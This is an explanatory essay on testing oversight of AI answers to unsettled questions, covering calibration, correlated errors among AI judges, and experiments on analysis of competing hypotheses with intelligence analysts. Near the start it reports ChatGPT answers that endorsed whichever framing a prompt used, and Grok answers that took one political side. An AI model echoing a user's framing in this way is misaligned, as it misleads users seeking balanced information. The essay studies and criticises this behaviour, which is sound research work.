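# Overseeing AI judgments on questions without settled answers

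## What unsettled questions are and why oversight of them is hard to test

Overseeing an AI system's answers means that somebody checks each answer and decides whether to accept it. When the answer is a sum or the name of a capital city, anyone can test the checker by comparing the checker's verdicts with the right answers. But people also ask AI systems where Covid-19 came from, whether a government will fall, and whether a law is fair. Many such questions are unsettled, meaning that when they are asked, there is no answer that all competent parties accept. This makes oversight hard to test, because there are no agreed answers to compare the checker's verdicts with.

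In 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs to four chatbots. When asked in one prompt why women enter tech at lower rates than men, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, attributed most of the gap to "differences in occupational interests and cognitive profiles between the sexes". Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* lists this answer among the failures of neutrality. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered the study that May, mainly for its finding that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

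It is hard to tell whether the verdict on Grok's answer was a good one, because researchers disagree about how much of the gender gap in tech is explained by interests. A reviewer who fails the answer penalises a true statement if the claim is true, and one who passes it approves an error if the claim is false. If nobody knows yet, the problem is the answer's confidence, which is a different complaint. Forum AI supports its verdicts by showing that its AI judges agree with experts. The company asked a bipartisan network of former Cabinet officials, economists, journalists and national security veterans what a good answer looks like, then adjusted a set of AI judges until their verdicts matched the experts' consensus 86% of the time. That figure measures how closely the AI judges match the panel, not whether the panel is right about women in tech, and it is not obvious what evidence would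 show that.

### Four kinds of question

How far anyone can test a reviewer depends a good deal on why the question is in dispute.

Some questions cannot be answered yet but will be settled by time. On 20 January 2010, traders on Intrade, a market in contracts that paid out if a stated event happened, put a 70% chance on Tiger Woods playing in a PGA Tour event before 30 April. They put a 7 to 9% chance on Osama bin Laden being captured or killed by the end of June. Both prices appear in the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a report on what the behavioural sciences could offer American intelligence agencies. Woods played that April, and bin Laden was not killed until May 2011, so by July 2010 anyone could check both forecasts against what had happened.

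Experts have settled other questions that the public still disputes. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, reports that six independent studies found between 90% and 100% of climate scientists convinced of human-caused global warming. In the report's own survey of 1,068 American adults, 59% thought warming was mostly human-caused and 27% thought it was mostly due to natural changes. A month earlier, a survey of 3,524 adults for Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* had offered "no solid evidence" of warming as a further option, and only 48% chose human activity. By the definition above, this question is settled, since the competent parties agree. It is still hard to oversee, because a reviewer whom a company picks from the public may well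 reject the correct answer. Picking educated reviewers would not obviously help. Pew Research Center found that 48% of Republicans with a postgraduate degree attributed warming to natural patterns, compared with 29% of those with a high school education or less.

Some questions divide experts. Physicists all do the same calculations in quantum mechanics but disagree about what the mathematics describes. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reprints the results of a 2025 survey by the journal Nature of more than 1,100 researchers. The Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional textbook view, was preferred by 36% of respondents, while 17% preferred accounts on which the theory describes only our knowledge, and 15% preferred many worlds, on which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Only 24% thought their preferred interpretation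 was correct. A reviewer who marks "Copenhagen" as the right answer therefore sides with the largest group but against nearly two-thirds of respondents. Because all the interpretations make broadly the same predictions, experiments may be unable to settle the question for a long time, though 58% of respondents thought they would eventually help.

Finally, some questions depend on values. Forum AI gave the four chatbots it tested a pair of prompts, one stating that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT failed because its answers endorsed whichever framing the prompt used, and Grok failed because its answers took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini passed. The voter ID dispute is partly about facts, namely how many eligible citizens lack ID and how much fraud the laws stop. But two people who agreed on those numbers could still disagree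 about how many lost votes are acceptable to prevent one fraudulent vote. A reviewer can check whether an answer treats both sides alike, but there may be no correct answer to compare it with.

Many real questions combine a disagreement about facts with one about values. On the question about women in tech, researchers disagree about the facts, and people also disagree about whether the gap is a problem.

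### What judging well would mean

An overseer is the person, panel or model that decides whether to accept an AI system's answer, and an oversight procedure is the fixed set of steps the overseer follows to decide. Researchers commonly picture a weaker judge whom they trust overseeing a more powerful model that they don't. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about this setup, complicates it by pointing out that judges are unlikely to start without beliefs of their own about the answer.

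Ground truth is an answer that is known independently of the judgment being tested and is good enough to score it against. Independence matters because if a reviewer's own opinion went into the answer key, a high score doesn't show that the judgment is right.

When the correct answers are known, one can check a reviewer's mistakes for bias, which is error that consistently leans one way, such as towards what the reviewer already believed. Suppose one reviewer wrongly rejects ten left-leaning answers and ten right-leaning ones, while another wrongly rejects twenty left-leaning answers and no others. Both make twenty errors, but only the second reviewer is biased.

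One can also ask whether the reviewer's confidence is reliable. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out to be true. For example, about 80% of the claims to which a calibrated judge gives 80% are true. The Brier score measures the quality of such probabilities as the mean squared difference between them and the outcomes, with a true claim coded 1 and a false one 0, so lower is better. The Woods forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

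Now take ten claims, of which six turn out true, and three judges.

| Judge | Stated probabilities | How the claims turned out | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate judge | 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 true | 0.24 |
| Discerning judge | 80% on five, 40% on the other five | 4 of 5 true, 2 of 5 true | 0.20 |
| Overconfident judge | 100% on the same first five, 0% on the rest | 4 of 5 true, 2 of 5 true | 0.30 |

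The base-rate judge is perfectly calibrated, because it said 60% for every claim and 60% of the claims were true. Its score is 0.24 (six claims at 0.16 plus four at 0.36, divided by ten). But it is useless as an overseer, because giving every claim the same number doesn't help anyone tell true claims from false ones. The discerning judge is equally well calibrated and separates the claims to some extent, so it gets a better (lower) score of 0.20. The overconfident judge separates the claims just as well as the discerning judge and calls seven out of ten correctly, but it scores worse than the base-rate judge.

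A little algebra shows where the differences come from:

Brier score = base-rate variance − resolution + calibration error

The base-rate variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is the same for every judge because it depends only on the set of claims. Resolution measures how far the share of true claims in each of the judge's groups is from the base rate. Here the groups were 80% and 40% true against a base rate of 60%, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The discerning judge scores 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. The overconfident judge has the same resolution but a calibration error of 0.10, because it claimed 100% for the group that was 80% true and 0% for the group that was 40% true, so it scores 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.30. A report that an oversight procedure is "well calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the procedure's resolution.

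A judge who says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25, whatever the answers are. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about Covid-19. Judges who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides scored 0.231. Those who heard a single AI system argue for one assigned answer scored 0.335, which is considerably worse than if they had said 50% for every claim.

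This arithmetic only works if the judge writes down a number before the outcome is known. The National Research Council complained that intelligence estimates used terms such as "unlikely" and "even chance", which mean different things to different readers, and that vague forecasts let forecasters give themselves the benefit of the doubt afterwards. It also warned of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who have learned the answer to exaggerate how much they knew beforehand.

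Testing whether probabilities are coherent, meaning that they follow the rules of probability, requires no ground truth. Someone who gives 40% to a lab leak and 75% to a natural origin for Covid-19, as exclusive explanations, has made a mistake, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) turns this idea into a general test for AI systems. The tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a certain way, then checks whether a model's answers break that relation. For instance, an event can't be less likely to happen by 2030 than by 2028. Incoherent answers can't all be right, but someone who gives the lab leak 99% and everything else 1% is coherent and may still be badly wrong.

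### Reliability and validity

When there is no ground truth, evaluators usually ask several reviewers and see whether they agree. This measures reliability, the degree to which reviewers give the same verdicts, but not validity, the degree to which the verdicts are right. Reliability can be high even when validity is low.

Suppose two reviewers each mark 100 answers as acceptable or not, and both mistakenly believe, say, that a cautious tone is a sign of accuracy. This leads both to accept 30 cautious answers that are wrong. On the other 70, they are both right 65 times and disagree 5 times. They therefore agree on 95 of the 100 answers, a rate most organisations would welcome. But both are wrong in 30 of those 95 cases, and if one reviewer is right in three of the five disagreements and the other in two, they are right on only 68 and 67 answers overall. If their errors had been independent,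 reviewers this accurate would have agreed only about 56% of the time.

Different AI judges can make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted labels. On one set of 400 pairs, three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a second set of 300 comparisons, about safety, their average accuracy fell to 71%, while the correlation rose slightly to 0.60.

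Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five smaller open models, each run with two prompt styles to make ten judges, had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models are equivalent to 1.4.

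Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would give. The errors were also skewed toward one label. On the items that every judge got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were false calls of "contradiction", the correct label for only 16.5% of items. This is bias in the sense above, and voting can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

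Such failures also seem to occur outside trick items. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five AI models marked physics answers, and on nine questions all five gave zero to an answer that a human marker had given full marks. The physics in those answers was sound, but the models failed to recognise them as correct because they were approximate or worded unexpectedly.

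AI models can agree unanimously on a disputed question without settling it. Opper's *Was Covid-19 created in a lab?*, a page from a software vendor, records six models' answers to its title, and all six voted no. At Kohli's average correlation, those six votes would count as about two. The models' answers also differed on whether the virus could have leaked from a lab. Sonar Pro's answer rejected both laboratory creation and a leak, while Claude Opus 4.6's left open the accidental leak of a natural virus. People still argue about a leak, and the vote on whether the virus was created doesn't resolve that dispute. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026) uses sparse records of past leaks to estimate that the chance of a highly transmissible virus escaping from the kind of project it considers is 0.1 or more per year.

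### Why the test is circular

Every result on validity above depended on somebody having the right answers. Hossain and colleagues could measure shared errors because they had trusted labels, and they advise keeping a small trusted set to do this. The physics study relied on a human marker. Kohli's answer key is the majority vote of 100 human annotators per item, so "wrong" there means disagreeing with most of those annotators. Majority vote is a reasonable standard for whether one sentence follows from another, but it would be a poor one for the causes of warming.

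Testing an overseer on unsettled questions is circular. The test requires trusted answers, but an unsettled question by definition has no answer that everyone accepts. Somebody would have to decide which answer to trust, and whoever decides that is acting as an overseer. Testing that second overseer would require more trusted answers.

Appointing better experts does not remove the circularity. Forum AI concedes in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that "metrics are only as good as the people developing and applying them." The company sensibly responds by choosing its people carefully, but that choice needs its own justification. Credentials are a weak justification. The National Research Council cites evidence that foreign policy specialists predict political events little better than well-informed lay people, and that experts lose their advantage over novices when the cues in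 a task are ambiguous.

Averaging the experts' ratings doesn't solve the problem either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) examines the standard practice of merging several human ratings into one "gold" label and preferring the AI judge that matches it most often. When raters disagree on principle, there may be no single correct label to recover. In the paper's experiments, existing validation methods could select a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the one other methods would have picked.

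Researchers who want to study disputed questions usually avoid the circularity. Rahman and colleagues wanted controversial claims on which people hold strong prior beliefs, but they also needed to know who was right. They chose 121 claims about Covid-19 that experts had already verified against journal articles. Part of the public still disputes these claims, but the experts have settled them. The results are informative about judges with strong beliefs, but applying them to questions that divide experts requires a further assumption.

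Several partial substitutes for ground truth exist:

- waiting for the outcome, where time will settle the question
- proxy questions, whose known answers the tester hides from the overseer
- coherence checks
- grades for the reasoning instead of the conclusion
- reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters by how well they predict other forecasters' judgments, and the wider family of peer prediction methods
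- cruxes, meaning checkable questions whose answers would change a disputant's view of the main one
- agreement between people who began on opposite sides

People were working on this problem long before AI answers existed. Structured analytic techniques, developed mostly by former intelligence officers, are written step-by-step procedures that aim to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. In the best known, analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst uses a matrix to rate each piece of evidence against every hypothesis. The National Research Council wanted all such methods tested under conditions close to those of real analysis.

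Scientists have tried to resolve disputes through adversarial collaboration, in which opponents run a joint study and agree beforehand on the test and how to interpret its results, usually with a neutral arbiter managing the process. The two sides are less likely than a like-minded panel to share the same mistake, and each has a strong motive to find the other's mistakes.

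## Analysis of competing hypotheses, tested on intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts routinely work on unsettled questions, and for the past two decades many of their employers have told them to use set procedures. Richards Heuer of the CIA and others had devised structured analytic techniques earlier, but these were optional until after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Before the invasion, American agencies had wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A popular explanation of this error was confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) recounts that the US Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 made the techniques mandatory, and that other Western countries, including Britain, brought in similar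 reforms.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, drew on interviews with managers, analysts and specialists in method. None of their agencies routinely measured how structured techniques affected the quality of analysis. The agencies graded samples of their finished papers, but the graders did not assess what the techniques had contributed or whether the conclusions were accurate. Advocates relied instead on "face validity", the argument that a technique is probably worth using if it is designed to prevent a known error and appears to do so.

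Artner and colleagues also read 63 intelligence papers, of which 18 used or mentioned a structured technique. The 18 generally considered a wider range of possible outcomes than the others, many of which assumed that current trends would continue. This doesn't show that they were more accurate, and analysts who choose to use a technique may be more likely to consider alternatives anyway.

### The eight steps and the scoring rule

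Heuer's own technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), is one of the most widely taught and the one that researchers have tested most directly. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, print the instructions that they gave to analysts. In short, the analyst should:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, making sure that no two of them can be true together.
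2. List the significant evidence, including assumptions and the absence of things one would expect to see.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Working along one row at a time, mark each item as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis, and give compelling items a double mark.
4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and consider whether to merge or add hypotheses.
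5. Add up the inconsistent marks for each hypothesis. The one with the fewest is provisionally the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or open to another reading.
7. Report the conclusion, including how likely the other hypotheses are and why they lost.
8. List future events that would support the conclusion and events that would count against it.

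The design targets confirmation bias in two ways. Working row by row makes the analyst compare each item of evidence with every hypothesis, despite the temptation to gather support for a favourite. Counting only inconsistencies prevents the favourite from winning just because the analyst has collected a lot of evidence that fits it, since much of that evidence may fit its rivals equally well.

The counting rule has odd consequences, though. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five pieces of evidence, each rated from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).

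| Hypothesis | Ratings of the five items | ACH score | Sum of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | −2 | 6 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1 | 0 |

ACH ranks B as more likely because B has the smaller inconsistency score. Four of the five items fit A very well and hardly anything fits B, but positive ratings don't count toward the score.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule of counting only evidence against a hypothesis comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific hypothesis but never prove it. Popper had in mind universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove. Intelligence questions are mostly about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single observation could rarely refute a claim like that outright. Evidence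 can make such a claim more or less likely, so it is hard to see why an analyst should count only the evidence against it.

The scores also depend on how freely an analyst uses −2, so analysts who agree about which evidence counts against each hypothesis, and roughly how strongly, can still reach different conclusions. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A, which gives it −5, and that three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. The first analyst uses −2 readily, gives B −6, and concludes that A is more likely. The second is more reluctant to use −2, gives B −5, and rates the two hypotheses as equally likely. The third never uses −2, gives B −3, and concludes that B is more likely.

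ACH also has no step for considering base rates (how common each possibility is before anyone looks at the evidence). This matters more for some problems than others, and it matters a lot in the main experiment on ACH.

### A question with a constructed answer

Fifty analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation took part in that experiment. They had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to learn ACH in a half-day session and then use it on a problem. The other half worked on the same problem however they liked and had their ACH training afterwards.

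The problem concerns a fictional region with four tribes, the Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo. The analysts' government has captured a randomly chosen inhabitant, and the analysts must judge how likely this person is to belong to each tribe. They know each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits are in each tribe. For example, 10% of the Acanda are under 40, compared with 90% of the Conda. They also know which of the traits the captured person has, and a truth serum guarantees that this information is correct.

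This avoids the circularity of testing judgment on unsettled questions by constructing the ground truth. The captured person is fictional and has no real tribe, but the problem states all the frequencies, so one can calculate the probabilities an ideal reasoner would give. Under Bayes' theorem, one starts with a tribe's share of the population and multiplies it by the proportion of the tribe that matches the captured person on each trait in turn. Doing this for all four tribes and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the last column here. The third column shows what the probabilities would be if the four tribes were equally common.

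| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from traits alone | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

An analyst who weighed the traits perfectly but forgot the base rates would name the Acanda, which is actually the least likely tribe.

ACH's scoring does no better on this problem. Suppose an analyst gives a tribe −2 (highly inconsistent) on a trait when only 10% of its members match the captured person, −1 (inconsistent) when 25% match, and a neutral or better score when at least 40% match. Every tribe then scores −7. An analyst who also counts 40% as inconsistent gets −9 for the Dengo and ranks them last, although they are the second most likely. Deleting weak evidence in step 4 can break the tie, but which tribe ranks first depends on which rows the analyst deletes.

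The answer key multiplies the traits' probabilities together, which is correct only if the traits are independent within each tribe. The problem doesn't say whether they are. The assumption seems fair, since Mandel and colleagues found no sign that the analysts had considered connections between traits, but a constructed answer can be wrong if the model used to produce it is wrong.

### What the experiment found

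Mandel and colleagues scored the analysts by mean absolute error, the average gap between an analyst's stated probabilities and the correct ones. The Brier score can't be used here because there is no outcome to score against. The error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it. Picking numbers at random would have given 0.33. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and the 95% confidence interval runs from ACH reducing the error by 0.02 to ACH increasing it by 0.11.

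Both groups gave incoherent probabilities. Their probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.77 in the ACH group and 1.54 in the control group. Again, the difference could be chance (p = 0.13). The analysts also judged whether the person was from a friendly tribe (Bango or Dengo) or a hostile one (Acanda or Conda), and those two probabilities added up to nearly 1 (0.95 with ACH and 0.98 without). Psychologists call this pattern the unpacking effect, in which people tend to give the parts of a possibility more total probability than they give the whole.

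ACH clearly helped in one respect, judging how useful each piece of evidence was. Analysts in both groups rated how useful each of the 12 traits was for working out the person's tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much each trait actually improves the chance of naming the right tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the control group. Going through the evidence row by row seems to teach people which evidence matters.

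But this knowledge didn't make the ACH group's answers more accurate. In the control group, analysts with a better sense of which traits were useful made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), but in the ACH group there was almost no such relationship (−0.10). Mandel and colleagues had not predicted this and recommend trying to replicate it, which seems right for a correlation among 25 people.

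They conclude that ACH can impede the quality of intelligence assessments, but their figures support a slightly weaker claim. The differences in accuracy and coherence are not firm enough to show harm, but an improvement of more than about 0.02 is unlikely on this task, so analysts probably gain little here from training that agencies have made compulsory. It may be more alarming that both groups did so badly on a problem where all the evidence was true and came with exact numbers.

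### Repairing the numbers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tried two ways of improving the judgments after the analysts had made them. The first, coherentization, replaces a set of probabilities with the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. Subtracting a quarter of the 0.2 excess from each number gives the nearest coherent set, which is 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. The distance between the two sets is the square root of the summed squared changes, √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.10, and it measures how incoherent the analyst's probabilities were.

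Coherentization reduced the average error across all 50 analysts by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. It helped the ACH group about twice as much as the control group, and afterwards the two groups were practically equal in accuracy. Most of ACH's apparent disadvantage therefore came from probabilities that were too high overall. Simply dividing each probability by the total instead did slightly better, with an error of 0.13.

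The second method, averaging all 50 coherentized sets, brought the error down to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the gain came from averaging just two or three analysts' sets, and giving more weight to the more coherent analysts didn't improve on a plain average.

The authors point out that averaging random numbers reduces the error by a similar amount, because random probabilities move towards 25% when averaged. Someone who knew nothing and said 25% for every tribe would have an error of about 0.13, which is lower than the average analyst's error even after coherentization. Much of the improvement from 0.23 to 0.09 therefore comes from pulling extreme numbers towards 25%, and only the last part, from about 0.13 to 0.09, has to reflect the analysts' knowledge.

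The analysts did know something, because their averaged probabilities came closer to the correct order of the four tribes as the groups grew, which did not happen with random numbers. But individual analysts had only a faint idea of how the tribes ranked in likelihood. Jon Baron, who gave feedback on the paper, took each analyst's four numbers and calculated the error for every possible way of assigning them to the tribes. After normalising, the average error was 0.16 across all these arrangements and 0.13 for the analysts' own.

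Both repairs take little effort, and an overseer can apply them without knowing the right answer. But they may not help as much on other problems, because all these figures come from one problem with one set of correct probabilities, none of which is very close to 0 or 1. If the correct answer had been 97% for one tribe, pulling everyone's estimates towards the middle would have helped much less. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the judges share, as the correlated AI judges in the previous section showed.

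### What the analysts wrote down

Dhami and colleagues (2019) examined the written workings of the same 50 analysts, produced on the same problem in the same session. According to their paper, the 2018 paper covers the questionnaire the analysts filled in afterwards. Because both papers report on one trial, their agreement is not a replication.

The analysts' workings show that few of them used ACH as Heuer intended. Only 5 of the 25 in the ACH group relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as step 5 requires, while 19 also added up supporting evidence. Since most analysts didn't follow the scoring rule, there is some doubt about one explanation Mandel and colleagues offer for their results, that the rule stopped analysts from using what they had learned about the evidence. The trial also tested ACH as people use it after half a day's training, so it is weaker evidence about ACH followed exactly.

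Agencies do not all teach the same method. A British Ministry of Defence handbook tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, score the answer from 0 to 4, and add up the scores. This procedure has the same name but is quite different, because it counts evidence that supports a hypothesis as well as evidence that conflicts with it.

The largest drop was in the use of base rates. Thirteen of the 25 untrained analysts used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with only 3 of the 25 who had learned ACH. A likely reason is that the ACH matrix has a row for each item of evidence but nowhere to put a base rate, so analysts who filled it in conscientiously left out one of the most important facts they had. A checklist for overseers carries the same risk, since people may stop thinking about whatever it leaves out.

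Nine of 25 analysts with ACH and eight of 24 without it correctly named the Conda as the most likely tribe. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer designed ACH mainly to counter confirmation bias, so it may be better to look first at whether it reduces that bias, and only then at accuracy. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports the earliest direct test. It was republished in 2008 with Lehner as first author, so the two versions also count as one study. The participants were 24 employees of a research corporation, who received 60 pieces of evidence about a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The cause of the explosion has never been established. Participants chose between a crew member ramming the powder bags in too hard, a spark from static electricity, and a gun captain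 planting a device.

The evidence came in four rounds. After each one, participants divided 100 points among the three hypotheses according to how likely they thought each was. The researchers then checked whether people who were more confident in a hypothesis also rated the next round of evidence as more favourable to it. This check can be used to look for bias on an unsettled question, because a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis equally well whether or not the reader already believes it. The check is imperfect, since someone who honestly reads the early evidence as pointing to static electricity may read the later evidence that way for the same reasons.

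Confidence correlated with later ratings at 0.28 in the ACH group and 0.36 in the other group, and the difference was not significant. People mistook evidence against a hypothesis for evidence in its favour, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. Instead, they gave more weight to evidence for whatever they already believed.

Among the 12 participants who had never worked as analysts, ACH appeared to help a great deal, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.77 without it. Among the 12 who had, it made no significant difference (0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without). The comparison among non-analysts is between seven people and five. It is also weakened by a difference in timing, because the ACH group rated each item on reading it, whereas the others rated all 60 at the end, when they had settled on a view. Cheikes and colleagues found no effect of this delay, but they tested for one only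 among the experienced analysts, not the group ACH appeared to help.

Untrained analysts in the British trial showed little confirmation bias, so ACH had little to remove. Of the 20 whose method was clear, 4 counted only supporting evidence, compared with 1 of 25 in the ACH group. Step 8, in which analysts list future signs to watch for, had no visible debiasing effect either. The ACH analysts who completed it listed 22 signs that would support their conclusion, 19 that would count against it, and 27 that could go either way.

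Two larger or more realistic experiments found no benefit from ACH. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that Whitesmith (2019) tested ACH on an intelligence scenario and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a case in which the suspect looked guilty and let them choose what further evidence to collect. According to *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias both preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and both lowered their estimates of guilt to a similar extent. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

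The 2024 paper adds an experiment on the layout of the matrix. Its 161 participants, mostly students, saw evidence already marked as consistent or inconsistent with two hypotheses. The researchers arranged the marks so that a person who counted only supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis, while a person who took account of conflicting evidence would choose the other. With ACH's layout, which puts hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, 62% chose the hypothesis favored by counting only support. That figure fell to 39% when the researchers swapped the rows and columns, so that all the evidence on a hypothesis ran along one row. With plain text it was 67%. If the result holds up, ACH's layout is worse than the swapped one at getting people to consider conflicting evidence, which is what it was meant to do. Perhaps the case against a hypothesis is easier to see when it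 is all on one line.

The same paper reports a test of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets on problems of this kind. Two-thirds balanced supporting against contradicting evidence, and 19% relied on support alone. This suggests that the bias ACH is meant to cure may be less common among analysts than Heuer feared. But the evidence came already rated, so the problems tested only how people combine ratings. The bias in the Iowa study was in the ratings themselves, and the Dutch test could not detect it.

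### The case for ACH

The most systematic defender of ACH is Coulthart, whose dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for three techniques, including ACH. A later article by Coulthart credited ACH with "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reject this, arguing that the studies of ACH available at the time were tiny, often lacked a proper control group and almost never measured accuracy. Their argument seems stronger, since one of the main studies, the Iowa experiment, had only 24 participants. Coulthart's dissertation also found that weighing evidence matters more than looking for disconfirming evidence. This is hard to reconcile with ACH's scoring rule, which counts only disconfirming evidence.

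Heuer meant ACH to rank hypotheses, not to produce probabilities, so it may be unfair to blame it for probabilities that add up to 1.77. Mandel and colleagues therefore checked the rankings too. The average correlation between an analyst's ranking and the correct one was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without, a negligible difference. In the written conclusions, one of 25 ACH analysts put the four tribes in the right order, compared with 2 of the 16 untrained analysts who had ranked all four. Twenty of the 25 ACH analysts had at least one tie, as one would expect from such a coarse scoring rule.

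For oversight, the most important defence of ACH is that it makes reasoning visible. In a chapter also called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends the method for controversial issues because it leaves an audit trail, showing what analysts considered and how they reached their judgment. A reviewer who can't check an answer can at least check the trail. This would be a good reason to use ACH even if it didn't improve accuracy, provided the trail shows the reasoning that led to the answer. In the British trial, the final conclusions of 9 of the 25 ACH analysts didn't match their own matrices, whereas all 16 untrained analysts whose workings were clear enough to judge reached the conclusion their workings implied. So in about a third of cases, a reviewer who approved an ACH analyst's matrix would have approved reasoning that didn't lead to the analyst's answer. Anyone can catch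 this mismatch, but only by comparing the matrix with the conclusion.

Defenders can object that real intelligence work is nothing like the tribe problem, because informants lie, reports are vague, and analysts don't get a table of percentages. Mandel and colleagues answer that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a memory aid that is useless with 12 tidy facts might still be valuable with hundreds of messy ones.

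Karvetski and Mandel responded to the objection with a messier experiment. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, none of them recruited as analysts, to judge whether suspects in graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence used words such as "likely", and it included informants of varying reliability. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether judgments were coherent, for instance whether the two probabilities added up to 1 and whether people gave similar answers to cases that differed only on the surface. ACH showed no advantage on any of these tests. This result agrees with the one from the tribe problem, but it is weaker evidence because coherent answers can still be wrong.

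*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) experimentally compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem. By Karvetski and Mandel's account, the judgments of people acting as analysts became less coherent after they used ACH and were no more accurate than those of a control group. Participants also tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as two independent pieces of evidence. Correlated evidence is common in real cases, as when several reports go back to one source. Mandel co-wrote all these experiments except the Iowa study, Whitesmith's, Maegherman's and the 2024 paper. Those four come from other teams, although Dhami and Belton, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with others, had worked with Mandel on the British trial.

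ACH might help analysts think of more hypotheses, but this has barely been tested. In the tribe, Iowa and graffiti experiments, the researchers supplied the hypotheses, so participants had almost nothing to do in step 1. Yet careful scoring can't lead analysts to the true explanation if they never think of it. RAND found that papers with structured techniques considered more outcomes, which hints that the techniques might help here. The little evidence on ACH itself isn't encouraging. In the 2019 paper, Dhami and colleagues describe research with 27 junior engineers in which ACH users did not consistently come up with more hypotheses than people using two other techniques.

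## Grading the reasoning when the answer is unknown

Heuer thought accuracy was the wrong test for ACH. In a 2009 lecture to the National Academies, he argued that it is hard to say whether a single probability was accurate, and that researchers should compare techniques by the quality of the analysis they produce. This would be convenient for unsettled questions, because a grader can read an argument without knowing the answer.

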